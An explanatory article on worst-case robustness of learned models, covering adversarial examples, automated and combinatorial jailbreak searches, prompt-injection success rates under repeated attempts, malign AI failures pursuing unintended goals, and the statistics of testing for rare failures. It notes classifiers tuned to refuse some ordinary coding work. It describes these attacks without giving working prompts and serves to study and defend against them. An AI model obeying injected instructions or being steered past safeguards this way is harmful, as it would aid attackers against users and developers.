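# Worst-case robustness of learned models and defences against rare catastrophic failures

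## What a worst-case guarantee promises

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Image classifiers, which label pictures, are learned models, and so are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers usually report a model's average-case performance, which is how well it does on average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as photographs like those in a test collection. A worst-case guarantee instead shows that the model never violates a stated property on any input in a stated set. One counterexample in the set refutes the guarantee, however well the model does on the other inputs.

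People want worst-case guarantees because some failures are catastrophic, meaning so harmful or irreversible that even one is unacceptable. If a car speeds up on a residential street and hits a pedestrian, a million earlier trips without incident do not make up for it.

### What training optimises

Training needs a loss function, which gives a perfect answer a score of zero and worse answers higher scores. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the expected loss over the distribution. Since nobody has the whole distribution, the algorithm uses the average loss over a finite set of examples instead.

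The average loss is convenient to minimize because the adjustment that helps on a randomly chosen training example is, in expectation, the adjustment that helps the average. Training can therefore go through a huge collection a few examples at a time. This method doesn't work for the largest loss. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) lists this among the reasons deep learning settled on the average. Another reason it gives is that a single outlier, such as a mislabelled example, can make the model with the smallest maximum loss meaningless.

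An average weights every loss by its probability. An input that turns up once in a million draws, with a loss of 1, adds one millionth to the expected loss. Reducing the loss on common inputs by a thousandth lowers the expected loss about a thousand times as much as eliminating that rare loss would, so training to minimise the average gives almost no weight to fixing the rare failure.

### Three quantities

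Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, which is never negative. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs with their right answers, $S$ a stated set of them, and $c$ the loss at which an error counts as a failure. Then:

$$\text{expected loss:}\quad R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

$$\text{failure probability:}\quad P(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\ge c\big]$$

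$$\text{maximum loss:}\quad M(f)=\max_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(f(x),y)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws from $D$, and $\Pr$ is the probability over the same draws. The maximum loss does not depend on $D$, so a rare input counts as much as a common one. When the property to be guaranteed is "no failure", a worst-case guarantee is a proof that $M(f)<c$.

A low expected loss limits the failure probability to at most $R(f)/c$. It limits the loss on any single input much less, because an input with probability $q$ can have a loss as high as $R(f)/q$, which grows without bound as $q$ approaches zero.

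This example uses two invented driving systems and five kinds of road scene. A loss of 100 represents a fatal collision, and any loss of 50 or more counts as a failure.

| Scene | Share of inputs | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road by day | 70% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Rain | 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Night | 9% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Roadworks | 0.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Lorry on its side across the lane | 0.1% | 7 | 100 |
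| **Expected loss** | | **0.2** | **0.2** |
| **Failure probability** | | **0** | **0.1%** |
| **Maximum loss** | | **7** | **100** |

Model B is at least as good as model A on 99.9% of inputs. About nine times in ten, a test on 100 randomly drawn scenes will contain no overturned lorry, and B's average loss will then typically be about half of A's. A buyer who relies on that test will choose B, even though its failure on overturned lorries can kill someone.

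An objective can include a term for tail risk. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, balances the expected loss against a separate term, such as the probability of a rare event, using a weight $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ penalises disaster more heavily, but a large enough reduction in expected loss can still outweigh an increase in the risk of disaster. A worst-case guarantee does not allow this trade-off.

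### Adversarial examples

Learned models also fail on inputs that, unlike the lorry, look entirely normal. An adversarial example is an input chosen, often by slightly altering an ordinary one, to make a model fail. In the classic image case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixels of a photograph of a panda by 0.007 on the scale used by the classifier GoogLeNet, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records that GoogLeNet changed its label to "gibbon".

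Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the way many small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are equal in size, they shift the sum by only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 pixels, the chosen change therefore shifts the sum about 100 times as far as the random one.

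A simple model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, which was an accurate measure of its average-case performance. It misclassified 99% when pixels were changed by a quarter of their range in ways chosen to cause errors, though people could still read the digits.

The problem remains after twelve years of larger models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, made small, bounded pixel changes that led GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe the content of a different picture, with success rates of up to 97%. The rate still reached 93% when they altered the image without querying the target model.

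With language models, the alteration is text. An attacker runs an automated search for a string that makes the model comply when appended to a request it would normally refuse. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with 50 harmful requests on three open models, each protected in turn by four fixed defences, using a search that took full account of the defence in place. The models refused none of the requests in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the twelfth.

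Defences that randomly scramble the input did far better in the same trial, with refusal rates between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues do not treat those rates as evidence of robustness. Randomness can make the inputs that cause failures harder to find without removing them. A successful attack proves that such an input exists, but a failed attack gives only an upper bound on the model's worst-case performance, which may be lower.

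### Threat models

A worst case is defined only over a set of allowed attacks. Without restrictions, an attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon or rewrite the classifier's parameters, and any defence would be meaningless. A threat model states the limits on what an attacker knows, may change and may try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls for specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks along similar lines. In the panda example, the attacker's goal might be to cause any wrong label, with full knowledge of the network and the ability to change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, in assuming that the attacker knows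 how the defence works.

In the notation above, the threat model fixes $S$. Changing the threat model changes the resulting number, which is why the survey *Physical AI* (2026) holds that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model.

Research on image classifiers mostly reports a hybrid of average and worst case, often called adversarial risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

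Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The formula takes the worst altered version $x'$ of each ordinary input, then averages over those inputs. A model can therefore score well and still have no protection around a few photographs.

Some researchers think even this demands too much. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, point out that training against the worst alteration reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and can require arbitrarily more data. They attribute much of this to tiny regions of the input space, and propose ignoring a small fraction $\rho$ of the possible alterations around each input. This may be a good trade-off when alterations occur by chance, depending on how often the system runs. It offers little protection against someone who searches for harmful alterations, because the search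 will end up in the ignored fraction.

### Chance, oddity and search

So it matters how a bad input arises. Random faults, such as sensor noise or a flipped bit in memory, don't depend on the model's weights, so their effects tend to cancel, as in the pixel sum. For these faults, the probability of failure under a realistic noise distribution is a fair measure of the danger.

Unusual inputs also arise in ordinary use, such as the overturned lorry. Nobody creates them deliberately, but they have structure, and a test set may contain hardly any of them. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) gives a harmless example, in which adding one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem left the right answer unchanged but sharply lowered the accuracy of the language models of the time. Random testing is a poor way to find the rarest such cases. Carlini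 and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion draws, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure.

The probability of failure does not matter when an opponent is searching for failures, because an opponent who finds a failing input within reach can cause the failure on demand. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the safety research group FAR.AI, describes an example. The group's researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games by steering play, through legal moves, into positions that KataGo handled badly.

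Imagining an opponent is useful even where none exists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth studying whether or not anyone would try to crash it. If a strong search finds no failures, chance is less likely to produce one. A proof goes further than a failed search because $M(f)$ covers every input in $S$, whether it comes from noise, circumstance or malice.

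### Learning with catastrophes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a general form of the problem in 2016 and called it "learning with catastrophes". An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can consult an oracle, such as a human reviewer, that judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is acting in the world, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means that the learning algorithm has failed. Two numbers describe the algorithm's performance: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

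Scoring catastrophes separately from reward prevents a large reward from offsetting a disaster. The oracle also makes training less dependent on the distribution $D$, because developers can look for catastrophes in situations that have never come up and retrain the agent on any they find. Christiano observed that, with a competent learner and unlimited oracle calls, repeating this process must eventually produce an agent that avoids catastrophe in every environment. However, the process searches through all possible environments, which takes exponential time.

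The formulation also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever happens in the world. That would be false if the oracle judged only outcomes, since one can always imagine a world where every available action leads to disaster. Christiano's oracle is therefore meant to condemn a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could fairly be expected to handle. The guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, so terrible outcomes remain possible. It is also hard to check once systems become more capable than their reviewers, because a disastrous action may look harmless to a person. For that case, Christiano wanted a judge made up of humans and AI that was more competent than the system in training.

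### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano narrowed the target again, because he thought that only malign failures need to be eliminated in the worst case. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its abilities to a goal that nobody intended. He called a failure benign when it comes from incompetence, meaning that the system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically or in a way that serves an outside attacker.

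Christiano compared benign failures to security holes in software. He argued that, like human incompetence, they can be very dangerous in a high-stakes setting but do not systematically push the world away from what people value. Malign failures do, and he regarded them as an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology.

He doubted that anyone could remove incompetence on every conceivable input. But he argued that malign failure takes skill, and that training builds skill only in parts of a model that do something on the training data. A malign failure would therefore have to reuse parts that were already active during training, where developers might detect them. He hoped that adversarial training, verification and transparency could prevent such failures, but warned that the reasoning was subtle and easy to get wrong.

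"Benign" is an awkward word for some of the failures it covers. A language model that complies after reading an appended string has failed benignly, even if the attacker gets something terrible from it. A car that hits a pedestrian because it misread the street has also failed benignly, though the 2016 formulation would count the collision as a catastrophe. Anyone who builds cars has to worry about both kinds of failure.

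Incompetence can also turn into competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Christiano gave the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the full power of the search goes towards satisfying the wrong preferences. He hoped to separate the two kinds of failure more clearly by training systems to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction, instead of training them to find the best possible outcome, but he called that hope highly speculative.

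## Why stopping most failures is not enough

A failure that is very unlikely on any one input can still be likely over a deployed model's working life, because the model handles so many inputs. An exposure is any occasion on which the model could fail, such as a scene on the road, a user's question or an attack.

### Repeated exposure

Let $p$ be the failure probability on one exposure, so that the model gets through it safely with probability $1-p$. If the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds on the next, the model gets through all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

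$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}$$

The approximation is good when $p$ is small. It shows that the result depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of failures.

| Failure probability | Exposures | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (a defence that stops 99%) | 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 (stops 99.9%) | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 (stops 99.999%) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
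| 1 in a million (a rare fault) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |

A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks lets through a tenth as many as one that stops 99%, but over 1,000 attempts it will still probably let at least one through.

A standard requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

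Repeating the same input can give a language model another chance to fail, because it generates text partly at random. A model can refuse a request once and comply with the identical request later. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) documents this effect and warns that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer when someone keeps asking.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance, those rates would have been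 38% and 99%.

The gap probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works in half of the scenarios and works 9.4% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is 4.7%, but repeated attempts can't succeed in more than 50% of scenarios. When $p$ varies like this, using its average in the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts in a randomly chosen scenario, but this offers little reassurance if the attacker can choose the scenario.

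The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt at one attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

### Failures that someone is looking for

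When an attacker is searching for failures, the cost of finding one matters more than $p$. If each attempt costs $c$ dollars and succeeds with probability $q$, which depends on the search method, the expected cost of the first success is $c/q$. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked and share it with others, who don't have to search.

A developer who patches 99 of every 100 failing inputs may make $p$ a hundred times smaller. An attacker who guesses blindly then needs about a hundred times as many attempts, but one whose method finds the remaining failures directly needs about as many as before. In the extreme case, somebody has already posted a working input online. Ordinary users may never type it, so $p$ is practically zero, but anyone who reads the post can cause the failure by copying it.

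Researchers have estimated the cost of this search for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe rather than a one-off toxic remark.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, that combine into more than 100 million variants. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about \$58 and \$278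 per jailbreak, respectively.

Experts then chose the combinations. Out of 500 attempts, they found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, which raised the success rate per attempt from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The models had the same failures as before, but the experts were better at finding them. The experts had not discovered new kinds of weakness, since their success rates across models and areas closely followed those of the random search.

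Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that if one exists, an attacker using the same random search would probably have to spend more than \$14,000 to find it. That is a large improvement on \$58, but the estimate covers only this toolkit, which excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. If Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can also try it on Grok.

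Attackers also reuse old failures. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by 0DIN, which looks for jailbreaks in AI models. Of the jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. By this count, Anthropic blocked more than nine-tenths of these jailbreaks between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. An attacker with the same collection could still have used 11 of them on the day Fable 5 was released, without any new research.

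New searches can also be short. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attack in which one model rewrites its prompts step by step to break another. Just over half of the attack's successes against Fable 5 came on the first step, and the yield had dropped sharply by the third. A defence that relies on attackers losing patience would have prevented few of these successes.

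### What a clean test proves

The exposure formula also works in reverse. Suppose testers run $n$ independent tests, drawn from the same distribution as real use, and see no failures. A failure probability of $p$ would produce a clean run with probability $(1-p)^n$. The testers can set aside every value of $p$ for which that probability is below 5%, which leaves

$$(1-p)^n\ge 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

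Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that the risk is at most about 3%. At 99% confidence, the upper limit rises to about 4.6%.

The rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful prompt injections against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that agents will meet, the 95% upper bound would be 2.3%. The 200 unsuccessful attempts on Opus 4.6 in its coding environment give a bound of 1.5%. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 random combinations without a universal jailbreak give 0.3%.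 If the sampling was uniform, that bound still allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million variants.

All these bounds apply only to inputs like the tested ones. Attackers can choose different inputs, so a random test that finds no failures gives no bound on what an attacker's search will find.

Even for purely random faults, the numbers become impossible quickly. Suppose a developer wants the chance of any failure in a billion uses to be below 1%:

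$$1-(1-p)^{10^9}<0.01\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p<1.005\times10^{-11}$$

By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about $3\times10^{11}$ tests without a failure. At 1,000 tests a second, that would take nine and a half years. At any scale, limiting the chance of any failure in service to 1% takes about 300 failure-free tests for every intended use. If the developer runs only as many tests as there will be uses, and none fails, the upper bound on $p$ still allows a 95% chance of at least one failure in service.

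Developers of language models test far less than that. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of queries with deployments that might handle billions a day, and tries to estimate the risk at deployment scale by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test.

The upper bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the bound as a deliberately cautious estimate can backfire when it feeds into a further decision. If a new system has passed 100 tests without a failure and an old one has a known failure rate of 1%, comparing the new system's upper bound of 3% with that 1% favours the old system, even if engineers have good independent reasons to think the new one is safer. They recommend including all available information in the calculation,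 though there may be little of it for failures nobody has ever seen.

### Testing life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone worried about language models. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) analysed it for programs such as flight controllers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software has a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and the program fails whenever one of them triggers a design flaw, so the failures look random from outside.

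Suppose a program may have at most a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about $10^{10}$ hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli observed that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies of such expensive systems. One failure is also a very poor basis for an estimate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the target would require about three times as much testing, with no failures.

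Slow systems can need much less testing time under their calculation. The time depends on the number of inputs a program must handle, so if it handles few and each test is quick, testers can get through them much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so at that test speed its testing would run no faster than real time.

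Fixing bugs as they appear would take far too long to reach the required reliability, because the last bugs show themselves so rarely. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs, fitting a curve to each program's improvement and extending it to the flight standard. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The curve predicted that this program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, the predicted time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures rest on the generous assumption that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

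Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so after each repair the remaining bugs are harder to find and fixing the next one helps less. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new bug, and ruling that out takes another long run without failures.

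Littlewood and Strigini's central argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has this chance of running for another $t$ hours:

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for another }t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is one half. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

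A strong prior belief reduces the amount of testing needed, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. In the simplest version of the model, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to end up with even odds of a million failure-free hours must have started with even odds of 999,000 failure-free hours. Such confidence is hard to justify. A good record with similar projects helps less than one might expect. If a development method has met its target on all ten previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it will do so on the next project is 11 in 12.

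Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that their basic message still held. The doubt was now whether testers could trust the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, and the test oracle, which judges the outputs.

For language models, the oracle that decides whether an output is a failure is a serious weak point. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of the harmful goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when another language model graded the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review. Both automatic checks overcounted successes. A grader that instead missed half of all failures would raise the bound from $3/n$ to $6/n$, and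 one that never detected a particular kind of failure would give no bound on that kind, however many tests came back clean.

Littlewood and Strigini also said that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and is not a fixed figure such as $10^{-4}$, as readers of their paper commonly concluded. For example, a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves layers of interacting software. They wanted engineers to state how confident they were in each claim, and to choose designs that make good evidence easier to collect. Another option, which they had raised in 1993, is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, which forced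 plant designers to add separate protection.

A large neural network is harder to check and repair than a conventional program. It has no short specification against which an oracle could check every output, and its developers usually cannot trace a failure to a faulty line and fix only that line.

### When a partial defence is enough

Partial defences are still useful, just as a lock that a burglar can pick still prevents some burglaries. Their value depends partly on how the losses from different failures combine.

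Some losses add up. If every successful attack costs $L$, then $n$ attempts cost $npL$ on average, and a defence that stops 99% of attempts removes 99% of the loss. Spam and small-scale payment fraud work roughly like this. Other losses are all-or-nothing, because the first success does the whole harm $H$ and later ones add little. A defence also has a cost of its own, since it refuses some legitimate uses. If it wrongly refuses a fraction $r$ of $m$ legitimate requests and each refusal costs $k$, the expected totals are:

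$$\text{losses that add up:}\quad npL+mrk$$

$$\text{all-or-nothing loss:}\quad \big[1-(1-p)^n\big]H+mrk$$

The next table uses invented figures. The system faces 1,000 attacks and a million legitimate requests, and each wrongful refusal costs \$5. The table compares a case where every breach costs \$1,000 with one where the first breach costs \$1 billion.

| Defence | Legitimate requests refused | Cost of refusals | Total if each breach costs \$1,000 | Total if the first breach costs \$1 billion |
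|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | \$0 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 million |
| Stops 99% | 0.1% | \$5,000 | \$15,000 | \$999.96 million |
| Stops 99.9% | 1% | \$50,000 | \$51,000 | \$632.4 million |
| Stops 99.999% | 5% | \$250,000 | \$250,010 | \$10.2 million |

When losses add up across breaches, the weakest of the three defences is the best value. Replacing it with the strictest would save only \$9,990 in breaches and add \$245,000 in refusals. When the loss is all-or-nothing, the weakest defence prevents almost none of it, and the strictest is easily worth the quarter of a million dollars it costs in refusals.

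The result for the catastrophic case holds for 1,000 attempts. With only ten attempts, the defence that stops 99% of them has a 9.6% chance of a breach, so it removes about 90% of the expected loss. A partial defence can help a great deal even against catastrophe if something else keeps the number of attempts low.

Stopping most attacks makes a successful one more expensive, which is a real achievement. An attacker who stands to gain less than the expected cost of success, $c/q$, has no financial reason to start. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak on biological misuse. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

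Another is the risk of getting caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability $d$. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 10%, this is about 9%, whereas an attacker who is never caught eventually succeeds. The protection weakens if the attacker can come back under another name, or if there are many attackers. If a hundred attackers each have a 9% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

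Anthropic had to defend this kind of reasoning in June 2026. Three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning of a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. The company had instead tried to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful ones through monitoring. It keeps customer data for 30 days for this purpose. It objected that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general rule, new releases would essentially halt across the industry.

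Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the details of the case support it fairly well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave an attacker little extra help. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker can still expect to get past it, but according to Anthropic the resulting answers lack the detail to help with an attack. However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

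Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then reaches harmless material first. This lowers the chance of serious harm from a small breach, but it also means the model sometimes refuses programmers' ordinary work.

The company has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can discover it. The first two concern the size of the loss, and the other two concern the effort and number of attempts. A narrow, laborious bypass that yields common knowledge scores low on nearly all four criteria, and a partial defence is adequate against it.

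Anthropic thinks it likely that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. If one of these got a model to help with a biological weapon, monitoring might allow the flaw to be fixed within hours. But if a capable attacker had already copied the instructions, closing the account would not retrieve them.

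## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A run of $n$ independent tests without a failure shows only that the failure probability is probably below about $3/n$. To estimate rarer failures, testers have to learn more from each test than whether the model failed. Language models allow this because they compute a probability for every text they could produce. Researchers with access to a model can read those probabilities, alter the model to make it fail more often, or study the numbers it computes internally.

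What an estimate means depends on what is random. A prompt $x$ comes from some distribution $D$. The model then usually draws its output $y$ at random, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. Two different probabilities follow:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{y\sim \text{model}(x)}\big[h(y)=1\big],\qquad P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\big]$$

The probability $p(x)$ is taken over random outputs for a fixed prompt $x$, while $P$ is taken over both random prompts and random outputs. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and all the randomness lies in the prompt. A tiny $p(x)$ for one prompt is little evidence that $P$ is small, since $p(x)$ may be far higher for another prompt.

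### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Anthropic's forecasting method accounts for randomness in both the prompt and the output. Each prompt $x$ has an elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that a sampled output shows the failure. Prompts that all pass a single test can differ in $p(x)$ by many orders of magnitude, and the highest values indicate how quickly the risk of a failure grows as the model receives more prompts.

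The tester first draws $m$ prompts from the same distribution as real use and measures $p(x)$ for each. Sampling thousands of answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the experiments mostly used a stand-in, the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer. That probability is the product of the model's probabilities for the answer's successive tokens.

Next, the tester converts each probability to a score by taking two logarithms:

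$$\psi(x)=-\log\big(-\log p(x)\big)$$

The score rises with $p(x)$. A prompt with an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ scores about $-2.9$, and one with a probability of 0.1 scores about $-0.8$.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. The researchers assumed the Gumbel family. In its tail, the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, falls almost linearly as $\psi$ increases.

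$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

The tester takes the ten highest scores, estimates the share for the $i$-th highest as $i/m$, and fits the line to those ten points by least squares. To forecast what $n$ prompts will bring, the tester finds the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed and then undoes the two logarithms:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=\exp\big(-\exp(-\psi_n)\big)$$

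Suppose that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line with $a=-3.32$ and $b=-14.28$. These invented values lead to the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Forecast elicitation probability $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

The riskiest prompt in this test would produce a failure about once in 10,000 attempts, so a tester who tried it once would almost certainly see no failure. Among 100,000 prompts, though, the riskiest is forecast to produce a failure about one time in ten. This forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit, because the failure probability of the riskiest of $n$ prompts exceeds the true value of $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*).

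The forecast tail also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once. That chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p(x_i))$, the earlier exposure formula with a separate failure probability $p(x_i)$ for each prompt.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 prompts would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts were within that range.

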